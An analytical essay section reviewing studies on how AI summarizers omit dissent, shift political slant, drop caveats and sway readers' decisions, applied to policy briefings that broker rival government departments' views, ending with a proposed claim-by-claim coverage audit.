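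Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of omission in *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*. To build their dataset, DiverseSumm, they collected 245 news stories, mostly from March 2023, with ten articles on each, and looked for questions that the articles answered differently. One question was what insulin prices meant for the healthcare system. Some articles said a legal price cap would save lives, while others said nothing guaranteed that companies would keep choosing people over profits. A typical story had two or three such questions, each with three or four different answers. GPT-3.5 drafted the questions and extracted the answers, and people checked them.

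They then asked four models to summarize the differences, and human judges counted how many of the answers appeared in each summary. GPT-4, the most advanced model, covered 37% of them, yet the judges rated about 96% of its sentences as faithful to the articles. A reader who checked every sentence against the sources would therefore have found few errors, even though the summaries left out nearly two-thirds of the disagreement.

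That version of GPT-4 could not process ten full articles at once, so it worked from five sentences per article. A version of GPT-3.5 that could process all ten in full covered 36%, so longer input alone did not solve the problem.

The summaries were more likely to include answers that many of the ten articles gave than answers from only one or two. This matters for multiple advocacy because a lone dissent is a rare answer. The models that worked from extracts did relatively better on rare answers than the ones that processed all the articles together, possibly because the extracts included the same number of sentences from each article, however many others agreed with it. An operator could copy this by having the model list each department's claims separately before it writes the summary.

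### Left, right and a missing centre

A more recent study, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026), used a different measure of fairness. It grouped 742 news articles into 181 events, each with at least one article from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning publisher, as rated by AllSides, which classifies news outlets by political bias. The study tested 13 models from three families whose weights anyone can download: Google's Gemma 3, Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It left out commercial models such as GPT and Claude because of the cost.

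When a model received equal numbers of left, centre and right articles, an even-handed summary should have been about a third each. Across the models, the centre's share ranged from 4% to 22%, the right's from 38% to 66%, and the left's from 25% to 54%. The larger Gemma models leaned furthest right, and the smaller Qwen models leaned left.

These percentages come from a classifier, a language model trained to recognize political leanings, and it may have labelled some sentences wrongly. A low score for the centre also does not prove that the summary left out what the centrist article reported. If all three articles gave the same facts and only two added a slant, the classifier could label a summary partisan even if it contained every fact from the centrist article.

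If the pattern also held for policy papers, the department with the middle position would lose the most space. A summarizer might then omit a compromise like the Budget Bureau's of 1957 without anyone deciding to leave it out.

The researchers also found that between 7% and 10% of the people, organizations and places in the articles appeared in the summary. Some loss is inevitable when a model condenses up to 5,000 words into a few hundred, and many of the names were surely unimportant. But a summary can easily leave out somebody who appears in only one article, along with whatever that person said.

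### Whether a larger model helps

The study's title refers to model size, measured by the number of parameters, which are the values adjusted during training. Within the Gemma family, the model with 12 billion parameters did best on four of the five measures, ahead of the one with 27 billion. Within the Llama family, the model with 8 billion also did best on four of the five, ahead of the one with 70 billion.

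The results for Qwen are mixed. Its largest model, with 72 billion parameters, came closest to giving left, centre and right equal shares, and it used the most neutral wording. But its summaries also strayed furthest from the actual mix of views in the articles. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi conclude that medium-sized models offer the best balance. Their figures support this better for Gemma and Llama than for Qwen.

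In 2023, Huang, Laban and colleagues compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found that coverage of differing answers improved with each increase in size, from 2.3 to 2.8 on a five-point scale. The two findings are compatible because a larger model could include more of the differing answers and still draw most of them from one side. Neither study is strong evidence about today's commercial models, but a government should not assume that the largest model available is also the fairest.

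Four instructions meant to make the summaries fairer had uneven effects. The most dependable one took the model through the task in steps, telling it to identify each viewpoint and represent it in proportion. Another gave the model each publisher's political leaning, which lowered the quality of the summaries. That result is a reason for operators to test any instruction that describes each department's known leanings before relying on it.

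In all three families, the fairness instructions also reduced the share of names that the summaries kept. The summaries became more balanced on some measures but also narrower. A briefing could therefore give two departments equal space by reducing each to its best-known argument.

The researchers also tried having the largest model in each family choose the fairest of the family's summaries. This made Llama's results more even on one measure, left Qwen's about the same and made most of Gemma's worse.

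### Newer models against human writers

Between March and May 2026, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues tested five much newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Their paper, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), compares the models' summaries with human ones on five kinds of text, from Chinese novels to European Union law. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 without knowing where it came from. The raters ranked the human summary higher in 66% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the model and the text.

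Human writers did better on including important information and staying true to the source, while GPT and Claude did better on coherence. A busy reader notices smooth prose immediately but has to check the sources to find a missing claim, so readers judging overall quality will tend to overrate the AI summaries.

DiverseSumm was one of the five collections. GPT-3.5 drafted its original references, which are question-and-answer pairs, so they are an odd standard for human writing. But Liu and colleagues paid people to write new summaries of 24 of its stories without AI. Raters scored these 0.44 points higher than the models' average for informativeness and 0.38 points higher for faithfulness.

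The gap is moderate, and the human writers had up to two hours for each summary. An official with one evening to read six long papers has less time and might not beat the same models. The ratings also don't measure whether the summaries included minority answers, since a summary can be informative about everything the sources agree on and still leave those answers out. The ratings therefore can't be used to tell whether the 37% figure from 2023 has risen to 50% or 80%.

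Better instructions narrowed the gap but did not close it. When a model first listed the most important claims with their supporting evidence, the human advantage on informativeness fell from 71% to 66% of comparisons. When the model instead checked its draft against the source and revised it, the human advantage on faithfulness fell from 68% to 64%. However, the researchers suspect that such revision tends to drop content the model rates as uncertain. Careful dissents often express a lot of uncertainty, so an operator who wants summaries to keep them would have to watch for this.

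### Caveats that disappear

A briefing can include a claim but leave out the limits its source stated. Suppose a drug lowered blood pressure in an eight-week trial of 200 middle-aged men. Shortening that result to "The drug lowers blood pressure" extends the claim to women, the elderly and people who take the drug for years.

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts to look for this kind of overgeneralization. Most of the models made broader claims than the scientists had, even when prompted for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases.

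Newer models, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from early 2025, tended to do worse than older ones. Models released since then may have continued or reversed this trend.

Liu and colleagues again provide the nearest comparison between the models of 2026 and human writers. One of their five tasks was to turn a scientific paper into an article for general readers. Newly written human versions scored 0.45 points higher for faithfulness than the models' average, the widest faithfulness gap in the five tasks. This is consistent with models still overgeneralizing, although the raters scored faithfulness as a whole and did not count overgeneralizations.

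On the same task, the original human articles scored below the models' average when the researchers checked them against the scientific papers alone. Their scores recovered once the researchers allowed facts from outside the papers, because the human writers had added background of their own. Such additions are useful in a newspaper, but in a briefing meant to represent rival departments, they would mix the drafter's own knowledge into the departments' arguments.

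Limits on scope matter in intelligence too. An agency might report new construction at two of the twelve sites it watches, and a summarizer might write that the country is expanding its sites. This error is harder to spot than an invented fact because every word has some basis in the agency's report. However, Peters and Chin-Yee measured how broadly conclusions were stated rather than how confidently, so their percentages are not an estimate of how often "probably" disappears from a briefing.

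They suggest testing models specifically for overgeneralization and lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token. An operator could also require the briefing to include the number of sites, sources or years behind each claim. This would take up space, but it would have revealed the problem in both the drug and construction examples.

### Tone, and what counts as bias

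Most work on framing in summaries has tried to remove it. *Multi-document Summarization through Multi-document Event Relation Graph Reasoning in LLMs* (Lei and Huang, 2025) aims for a neutral summary of each group of three American news articles on the same event, one each from a liberal, a centrist and a conservative outlet.

In their method, software first picks out the events that each article mentions and labels any moral judgment attached to them, such as care, harm or betrayal. It then links the events within each article, recording which came first, which caused which, and which formed part of a larger one. Finally, it matches events across the three articles. The resulting network of events and links, called a graph, shows which events all the outlets reported and which only one chose to include. The summarizing model receives this graph along with the articles.

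In one example, two articles covered a court's refusal to reinstate President Trump's travel ban. The liberal article said he was challenging the constitutional checks on his power, and the conservative one said his administration would use "all legal means" to protect Americans. Without the graph, Llama 2's summary repeated the liberal article's phrase and omitted the court's refusal. With the graph, the summary included the refusal and left out the phrase.

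On an automatic score of ideological slant, where lower is better, GPT-4 went from 76 with a plain request to 32 when told to work out the event graph first. The graph may not account for all of that drop. GPT-3.5 went from 77 to 32 with the graph, but just one example of a good neutral summary brought it down to 44, almost three-quarters of the same improvement. These are old models, and a current one might need neither the graph nor the example.

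Human raters scored plain GPT-4 highest for recovering the articles' content, but rated it less neutral than an older specialized system that recovered much less. Llama 2 improved in both content recovery and neutrality when it had the graph, so a summary can become more neutral without losing content.

However, a custodian may want to keep what these researchers call bias. Their method treats an event that only one article reports as a sign of selective reporting, and a neutral summary tends to leave it out. If a summarizer had kept only the parts of INR's lone dissent on Iraq's nuclear programme that the other agencies shared, it would have scored well for neutrality but failed as a broker, because it would have left out the disagreement.

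A custodian could use the same graph to list claims that appear in only one paper under the name of the department that made them, instead of filtering them out. This would require changing only the instruction, not the software that matches events across documents. Lei and Huang did not test this, and they note that their graph still misses relations that a text only implies. Diplomatic prose may leave many relations implicit.

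In their 2026 study of news summaries, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi also measured tone, using another classifier to judge whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral towards the person or thing it discussed. Depending on the model, between 36% and 53% of sentences were neutral. They also compared the attitude towards the two names mentioned most often in the articles with the attitude towards them in the summary. All 13 models changed that attitude by a similar amount, and none of the four fairness instructions made much difference.

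That last result suggests that telling a summarizer to preserve each department's tone might not work. The researchers think such attitudes may be too deep in the model for an instruction to change, but they did not test this explanation. Their measure also doesn't show how often a summary made a reader think better or worse of someone, which is what a foreign minister discussed in the summary would care about.

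### Which paper comes first

The order of the documents seemed to matter in the 2023 DiverseSumm tests. The more faithful models drew most heavily on the first and last of the ten articles and neglected the middle ones. A summarizer with the same bias, given agencies' papers in alphabetical order, would have favoured the CIA and the Treasury over the State Department's INR every time.

Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) found no such effect when they ran every model four times, once with the articles in random order and once each with the left, centre and right articles first. Neither quality nor fairness changed significantly. But this was an easier test than six long assessments would be, because each event had only about four articles, totalling under 5,000 words, which left little text in the middle to overlook.

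The order of the papers can also carry over into the briefing. Liu and colleagues found that, in all five collections, their 2026 models followed the order of the source more closely than human writers did, who were more willing to rearrange the material to suit the argument. Whoever orders the papers for a model may therefore also decide what the briefing opens with. An operator can check for this by shuffling the papers and running the summarizer several times, which takes little effort.

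### Writing for a particular reader

Developers also want each summary to suit its reader. *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries* (2025) instructs a model to report only the conflicting information in a set of news articles. In one version, the model is also told what the user wants to know and must leave out irrelevant conflicts.

This sensible-sounding approach makes what is left out depend on the question. A president who asked only what a policy would cost might never learn that a department objected to its timing. Leaders often don't know which disagreements to ask about, and one reason to have a custodian is to tell them.

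Tailoring a briefing to the reader's opinions would be riskier than tailoring it to a question. Because raters' preferences shape its training, a summarizer with access to a president's speeches might put first the paper that matches her views. A researcher could test this conjecture by running the same papers through a summarizer twice, telling it once that the reader favours a strike and once that she opposes it, and comparing what each briefing leaves out.

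### Settling the disagreement before writing

All these methods leave the language model to handle the conflict while it writes. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles the conflict before any writing begins. It identifies the beliefs expressed in each source, combines them using a fixed mathematical rule, and then has a language model write the text.

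The test covered 914 films. For each film, the system received about 94 short reviews and had to write a summary like the one-sentence verdicts on the website Rotten Tomatoes. A model first recorded whether each critic liked or disliked seven aspects of the film, including the plot, the script and the performances. Critics openly disagreed about at least one aspect in roughly 40% of the films.

The rule then compares every possible overall verdict, meaning every combination of good and bad across the seven aspects. For each verdict, it counts the points on which each critic would disagree and adds up the counts. The verdict with the smallest total wins. If several tie, the system averages them. A language model turns each part of the winning verdict into a short sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence", and then combines the sentences into a paragraph.

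The Iraq dispute is a smaller example of this. The agencies disagreed about whether the aluminum tubes were for centrifuges and whether Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The CIA answered yes to both questions, the Energy Department answered no to the first and yes to the second, and INR answered no to both.

| Possible verdict (tubes, programme) | Disagreements with CIA | With Energy | With INR | Total |
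|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| No, yes | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Yes, no | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| No, no | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

"No, yes" has the smallest total, so the briefing would state that the tubes were not for centrifuges but that Iraq was rebuilding its programme. This is the Energy Department's view. The briefing would omit the CIA's view of the tubes and INR's view of the programme.

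Adding the Defense Intelligence Agency, which agreed with the CIA, raises the totals to 3, 3, 5 and 5. The first two verdicts now tie, and their average is a plain yes on the programme and one-half on the tubes, so the system's output now shows a dispute about the tubes. One more agency on the CIA's side would break the tie and change the verdict on the tubes to a plain yes.

Unless the operator adds constraints that link the questions, the total is the sum of the disagreements on each question, so the rule can settle each one separately and will always choose the answer that most of the sources gave. With yes-or-no answers and no constraints, the method is therefore a majority vote on each question, although Aghaebe and colleagues present it as an alternative to collapsing disagreement by majority vote. If 60 critics liked the script and 34 hated it, the text would describe the script as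 good.

### How the method compared with direct prompting

The researchers compared their system with a simpler method that puts all the reviews into one prompt and asks for a summary reflecting the full range of opinions. GPT-4.1 graded the summaries on a ten-point scale. One grade was for contrast, meaning how clearly the summary expressed disagreement among the critics.

| Model | All reviews in one prompt | Beliefs combined first |
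|---|---|---|
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama, 8 billion | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The method greatly improved the two Llama models' scores and barely changed Qwen's. Part of Llama's improvement is less impressive than it looks because, in the paper's example, both Llama models responded to the direct prompt with computer code or instructions for writing a summary instead of a summary. Almost any text about the film would have scored higher, and combining seven short sentences was a much easier task.

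GPT-5, by far the strongest of the five, expressed disagreement better when it worked directly from the reviews than when it combined the beliefs first. It also did slightly better on coverage and on showing how common each opinion was. But combining the beliefs first improved its scores for preserving whether the critics' opinions were positive or negative, and for supporting its claims with the reviews.

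It is odd that a rule that discards minority opinions should score above 6 for contrast with any model. The film example suggests that the grader may have counted "good acting, bad script" as disagreement. After the system combined the beliefs, the summaries contrasted good performances and visuals with a weak plot, but they did not say that critics disagreed about any of these. GPT-5's direct summary of the same film did report the praise from a minority of critics.

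A government with access to a leading model would therefore gain little from adopting the method as it stands, but the first step could still be valuable by itself. A table of each department's yes or no answers is short, and each department could check its own row before anyone wrote a briefing. Instead of applying the majority rule, the operator could then report every split and name the departments on each side.

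Such a table would still need to allow answers other than yes and no. The method can process graded answers, but its rule skips missing answers. If an agency concluded that the evidence was too weak to decide, and the system recorded that as a blank, the agency's doubt would not affect the result.

### From news and film reviews to classified papers

None of these experiments used rival government assessments. The closest material is probably the European Union legislation in Liu and colleagues' study, since it is official, dense and full of conditions. New human summaries of it scored about half a point higher for informativeness than the models' average. But a law is a single agreed text, so it contains no disagreement that a summary could omit.

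Policy papers are also much longer than the sources in most of these tests. The film reviews averaged 21 words, whereas the Iraq estimate ran to 90 pages. Critics usually form their opinions separately, but agencies may rely on the same source, and a method that counts opinions would then count that source twice. News articles about the same event share many facts, but two departments may write about different questions and disagree only in what their papers imply.

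In other ways the government's material could be easier to summarize. Journalists rarely say that a rival newspaper is wrong, while an agency that dissents from an American intelligence estimate puts its name to the dissent and often explains it. A summarizer doesn't have to infer a disagreement that has its own heading, though it could still omit one that appears in an unrelated annex.

The declassified Iraq papers would make a good test, except that current models have almost certainly learned how the dispute was resolved. A summarizer that gave INR's dissent a prominent place might be drawing on twenty years of articles about the aluminum tubes. Researchers would get a cleaner result from an obscure dispute, or from papers that a government had not yet released.

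## Whether readers' decisions follow the summary

A slanted briefing does no harm if the leader would have made the same decision without it. But wording alone can sometimes change a choice. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 Americans and to choose between two programmes against it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 lives saved. Of 152 respondents, 72% chose the certain programme.

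Another 155 people got the same choice described in deaths. The certain programme meant that 400 people would die, and the gamble gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22% chose the certain programme. The outcomes were identical in both versions, so the 50-point gap came from the wording.

*CogBias* (2026), a paper on biases in language models, cites a 1998 review of many experiments that found framing had a moderate effect on people's decisions. It also cites work in which language models were about as susceptible to framing as people are, so asking a second model to correct the first one's wording may not help much.

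Experience in government doesn't seem to protect people from framing effects either. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2018) found in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* that framing strongly affected the risks serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were willing to take in decision problems. Banuri, Dercon and Gauri (2019) found framing effects among World Bank staff and British aid officials in *Biased Policy Professionals*, although a further experiment suggested that discussion could reduce some of their biases. None of these people were choosing whether to go to war, but they are closer to a president's advisers than students are.

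A summarizer could avoid the framing effect in the disease problem by giving both figures, 200 saved and 400 dead. Most framing in a briefing is harder to neutralize because it consists of emphasis. A page that dwells on the harm from delay contains different considerations from one that dwells on the risk of escalation, and covering both fully takes twice the space. Most of the experiments with AI test framing by emphasis.

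### Reading a one-sided summary

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the case of a leader who gets a slanted briefing along with the agencies' papers. In April 2025 the researchers showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four neutral ones. About four in five participants also saw a 100-word summary that GPT-4o had written from those results, under instructions to mention only the benefits or only the harms.

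The summary shifted readers' attitudes even though it added no information and a third of the page contradicted it. Summaries of the benefits raised attitudes by 0.38 points on a six-point scale, and summaries of the harms lowered them by 0.40. Each shift is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If attitudes follow a bell curve, a random reader of the favourable summary would hold a more favourable view than a random reader without a summary about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

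Summaries of the harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, while summaries of the benefits had no clear effect on either. Putting the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on intentions or policy support.

The opposing results didn't cancel the summary's effect. It is unknown how much they weakened it, because no participants read the summary without them. Participants couldn't click on the results, and half finished the study in under five minutes.

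A less crudely one-sided summary can have a similar effect. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and of student protests in 1968 that called for minority history to be taught. The accounts came from Wikipedia or GPT-4o, and all were factually accurate. Readers then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

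| Account | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no slant requested | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The liberal version shifted liberals, moderates and conservatives, whereas the conservative version clearly shifted only conservatives. The result for the ordinary version is less certain because it appears in the full sample but not within any of the three groups, and Wikipedia may have its own slant. Daniel Karell, the senior author, called the effects "modest" in AlphaGalileo's *AI’s hidden bias* but said they could compound in people who use chatbots often. That is plausible for a president who gets a briefing every morning, though the experiment tested only a single sitting.

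A summary does not always influence readers more than its source does. According to *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026), news summaries were on the whole less slanted than the articles they summarized. The Defense Department's own paper might therefore sway a leader more than an AI summary of it would.

### Headphones and cars

The largest effect in this literature comes from a shopping experiment. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how 70 people read either an original product review or an AI summary of it. Those who read the summary said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the original. But the researchers had deliberately picked examples in which the summary drastically changed the review's tone, for instance from negative to positive. The products were items such as headsets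 and headlamps, nobody spent any money, and the models in the wider study were mostly small, with GPT-3.5 the best known. The 32-point difference shows what can happen when a summary reverses the tone of its source. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) treats how often summaries change a text's tone as a separate question.

Summaries influenced decisions much less when people were spending real money. *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, by Choi, Ghose and colleagues, reports a field experiment that ran from November 2024 to August 2025 with 152,634 users of an Asian website that sells cars at an average price of about $62,000. About 2.5% of visits led to a request for a dealer consultation when the page carried an unlabelled summary of reviewers' praise and complaints, compared with 2.7% when the summary left out the complaints.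 Purchases rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, a difference that could easily be chance.

These figures come from conference slides, and the cars already had good reviews, so there may have been few serious complaints to omit. Still, a president is more like a buyer who can read the reviews and question a dealer than like someone who reads one paragraph about a headlamp.

### Questioning the assistant

A leader can also ask questions, but an older experiment suggests that how well this protects against a slanted text depends on who answers. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), 299 Democrats and Republicans each played a mayor dividing leftover funds among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant proposed a division, discussed it with an AI assistant, GPT-3.5, and then made a final decision. For some participants,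 the researchers had slanted the assistant by adding hidden instructions to every message, much as an operator could slant a summarizer.

The biggest changes came when people talked to an assistant from the other side. The table gives the average change in each share of the budget, in percentage points.

| | Education | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with a conservative assistant | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
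| Republicans with a liberal assistant | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

Participants had to exchange at least three messages with the assistant and averaged five. Some argued with it. The slanted assistants used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different themes. The conservative one, for example, talked more about security. Participants could only ask the assistant, so they had no adviser from another department who might have pointed out what it kept leaving out.

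Almost half of the participants asked the assistant for its opinion on the budget. A leader who asks a briefing tool for its opinion is no longer using it as a broker. An operator could prevent this by having the tool answer only with passages from the departments' papers.

### Warnings, labels and expertise

Of the people who talked to a slanted assistant, 54% recognized its bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognizing the bias reduced its influence, although the groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit. People who said they knew more than most about AI seemed somewhat less affected, but only on some measures.

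A warning beforehand may work better than noticing the problem later. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 Americans whose views on an economic question differed from those of most economists. In December 2025 and January 2026 they discussed the question with ChatGPT 4.1, which had instructions to persuade them truthfully. The model was less persuasive to those who had first read a warning that its training data favoured the opposing party. But this means the warning weakened the effect of truthful arguments for a position that most experts hold. Similarly, a government department that expected to lose could tell the president that a rival had built the summarizer, and she might then discount a fair briefing.

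Warnings about mistakes seem safer than warnings about partisanship. In a medical setting, Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, told participants either an AI system's accuracy or its risk of error. Those who read about the risk of error followed less of the system's wrong advice. The framing effect from the disease problem helps the reader here, and a briefing could use it by stating how often the summarizer has dropped a dissent instead of how often it has kept one.

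Merely labelling a text as AI-generated has less predictable results. When Choi and colleagues labelled the summaries of praise and complaints this way, requests for consultations rose from about 2.5% to 3.0%, but purchases fell from 0.10% to 0.05%. The researchers think shoppers took the label to mean that the system had processed many reviews, which made both the praise and the complaints more credible. They didn't test that explanation directly, and the number of purchases was small, falling from 70 to 38. But if the explanation is right, labelling a president's briefing to make her cautious could make her trust it more.

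Subject knowledge offers some protection. In the search experiment, favourable summaries had more influence on people who knew little about the topic and on people who trusted AI in general. Harm summaries had about the same influence however much people knew. Xu and colleagues measured familiarity only after participants had seen the page, so the summary may have affected how familiar some of them said they were. A president will know some subjects well, but probably not an obscure country in a sudden crisis.

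### Deferring to the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn had 9,000 adults in nine countries identify aircraft with help from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the problem levelled off among those with the most. The participants were members of the public and the study predates today's models, but the pattern is a reason not to give ministers only brief AI training.

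People often keep their own judgment when an AI disagrees with them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which participants decided whether a set of twelve faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw an AI system's answer. They switched on about 33% of trials when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

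These participants had committed to an answer before they saw the machine's. A leader who reads the briefing first has no earlier answer to defend, so asking her to write down a provisional view beforehand might make her harder to sway, though it might also make her stubborn.

### When readers get both frames

The strongest reason to doubt that a slanted sentence will change readers' decisions is that people in politics seldom hear only one side. In *Political Preference Formation*, James Druckman (2004) tested framing problems like Tversky and Kahneman's, but gave some participants the opposite framing as well and had others discuss the problem in groups whose members had read different versions. Both kinds of competition reduced the effect of framing and often eliminated it. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) reached a similar conclusion in *The Structure of Political Argument and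 the Logic of Issue Framing*. In one of their examples, people decided whether an extremist group should be allowed to hold a rally. An appeal to free speech alone raised support for allowing it and an appeal to public order alone lowered support, but people who got both tended to choose in line with their own values.

Multiple advocacy routinely provides this competition. In the Korea dispute of 1957, one department could talk about modernizing American forces and another about the armistice, and Eisenhower would hear both. A summarizer that blended their papers might write "new equipment, subject to conditions", which favours neither department. But the reader would no longer see the two descriptions that would have checked each other, so nothing would counter any slant left in the summary.

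Druckman's participants didn't need a debate to benefit from the opposite framing, so a single briefing that prints each department's case in the department's own words should preserve much of the competition between frames. The danger comes from blending the cases, which an operator can turn off.

Readers may not realize that a blended summary has hidden a conflict. *First Impressions* (2026) cites a study of social media in which AI summaries led people to think that polarized discussions were balanced. In the same study, showing what percentage of commenters agreed made people conform more to the majority. If leaders react the same way, reporting that "four agencies out of five" hold a view could weaken the dissenting agency's case, even when the briefing gives its reasons in full.

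Readers do notice some distortions. For *Lost Before Translation* (2026), researchers took a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker and passed it through AI systems about a hundred times. The final version still contained all four of the original's arguments, which concerned free speech, education, safety and the university's reputation. But readers rated its balance at 4.46 out of 7, compared with 6.46 for the original, and they attached more importance to safety than readers of the original did. A briefing would go through a few such passes at most, but the result shows that including every argument is not enough for readers to find a text fair.

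Competition between frames helps less with questions of fact, which is an important limit for intelligence. Sniderman and Theriault judged people's choices by whether they fitted their values, which makes sense for opinions about a rally. But whether Iraq wanted aluminum tubes for centrifuges or for rockets is a question of fact. Hearing the CIA and the Energy Department argue would have made Bush less dependent on either one's wording, but he would still have needed their evidence to judge which was right.

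### What British officials did with AI-based intelligence

All the AI experiments above used members of the public. The best evidence on senior officials comes from *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, by Hughes, Carter and colleagues at the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of Britain's Alan Turing Institute (2024). The signals intelligence agency GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for ministers, commissioned the study. Between June 2023 and January 2024 the researchers interviewed or held focus groups with 30 people, mostly from government, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a threat to an election. The officials received assessments based on the invented output of an AI system that sorted material into categories.

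The officials didn't defer to the AI's output. They examined it much more closely than they would normally examine intelligence, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They treated its output as a reason to investigate, but not as enough by itself to justify drastic action. The officials knew that researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than usual.

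The officials varied widely in their ability to judge what they were reading. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision." George worried about advocates having unequal staff and access, and with AI, unequal technical fluency may become a further problem. A secretary of state who can't tell whether the system's error rate matters will find it hard to challenge a defence secretary who can.

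Hughes and colleagues recommend reporting in layers. The assessment should use plain language that any minister can follow, with technical details available on request and an optional short expert briefing before a major decision. Analysts would condense a system's many error measures into two, its accuracy and its past consistency, and then into a single confidence rating. That rating would help them choose among the standard probability phrases that British assessments already use. Participants thought that in most cases the final text need only state that AI had contributed.

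This is deliberate uncertainty absorption, and for a busy minister it is probably unavoidable. One participant thought a report had failed if it demanded "any skill and interpretation" from its reader. But the scheme suits a classifier better than a summarizer, because somebody can count a classifier's errors. A minister could not tell from a rating of "high confidence" whether that morning's briefing had left out the State Department's main condition.

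The officials' suspicion may not carry over to summaries either. They knew they were looking at the output of an unfamiliar system. A fluent summary of what State and Defense think resembles other briefings they have read, and they would know a machine wrote it only if it were labeled.

### Before the meeting and after it

After reading a briefing, leaders usually question the person who delivered it and hear from advisers who know the subject. Few of the experiments allowed anything like this, so they may overstate how much a slanted summary would change a final decision. In Chivvis and Kavanagh's Taiwan workshop, which included human experts, the AI assistant became only one of several sources of advice.

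People at the meeting can correct a briefing only if one of them knows what it left out. If State's representative attends and has read the briefing, she can supply the missing condition in a sentence. If she has not read it, she may assume the president already knows about the condition. The briefing also affects which questions the president brings to the meeting and, in a crowded week, whether the president holds one at all. Results from people who read a text once and then chose may therefore apply better to Nixon, who preferred not to face his advisers' disagreements, than to Eisenhower, who wanted to listen to the debate.

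## How the curation could be checked

A leader who reads only the briefing can't tell what it leaves out, so somebody else has to compare it with the departments' papers. They can check each briefing before she reads it, or test the summarizer in advance, when nobody is waiting for the result.

### Counting claims agency by agency

A coverage audit should start before the summarizer runs. Each agency lists the claims in its paper that matter to the decision, including its caveats and dissents. A checker then marks each claim as present, weakened or missing in the finished briefing.

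Suppose four departments submit 20 claims between them and the briefing keeps 12.

| Department | Claims submitted | Claims kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 8 | 7 | 88% |
| State | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| Treasury | 4 | 1 | 25% |
| Energy | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All four | 20 | 12 | 60% |

The one-page briefing covers 60% of the departments' claims but none of Energy's, so the leader will learn nothing of what Energy thinks. This omission is hard to see in the total because Energy submitted only a tenth of the claims. An operator who reported only the total could raise it to 65% by restoring Defense's one missing claim, without adding anything from Energy. A briefing of the same length could have included at least half of each department's claims by keeping five from Defense, four from State, two from the Treasury and one from Energy.

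Some would object that even this gives Defense too much space. In their study of news summaries, Huang and colleagues used two measures of fairness that can conflict. Under one, a summary is fair if each side gets an equal share of it. Under the other, it is fair if each side's share matches its share of the sources. Equal shares of 12 claims would mean three per department, which is more than Energy submitted. Proportional shares would mean about five for Defense and one for Energy. The operator should choose a standard before seeing the briefing, so that he can't pick whichever one it happens to meet.

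An audit that checks only whether each claim appears would have caught the omissions from the White Paper on Iraq, but it would not have flagged that the estimate put the uranium dissent on page 84. The checker should therefore also record where each claim appears.

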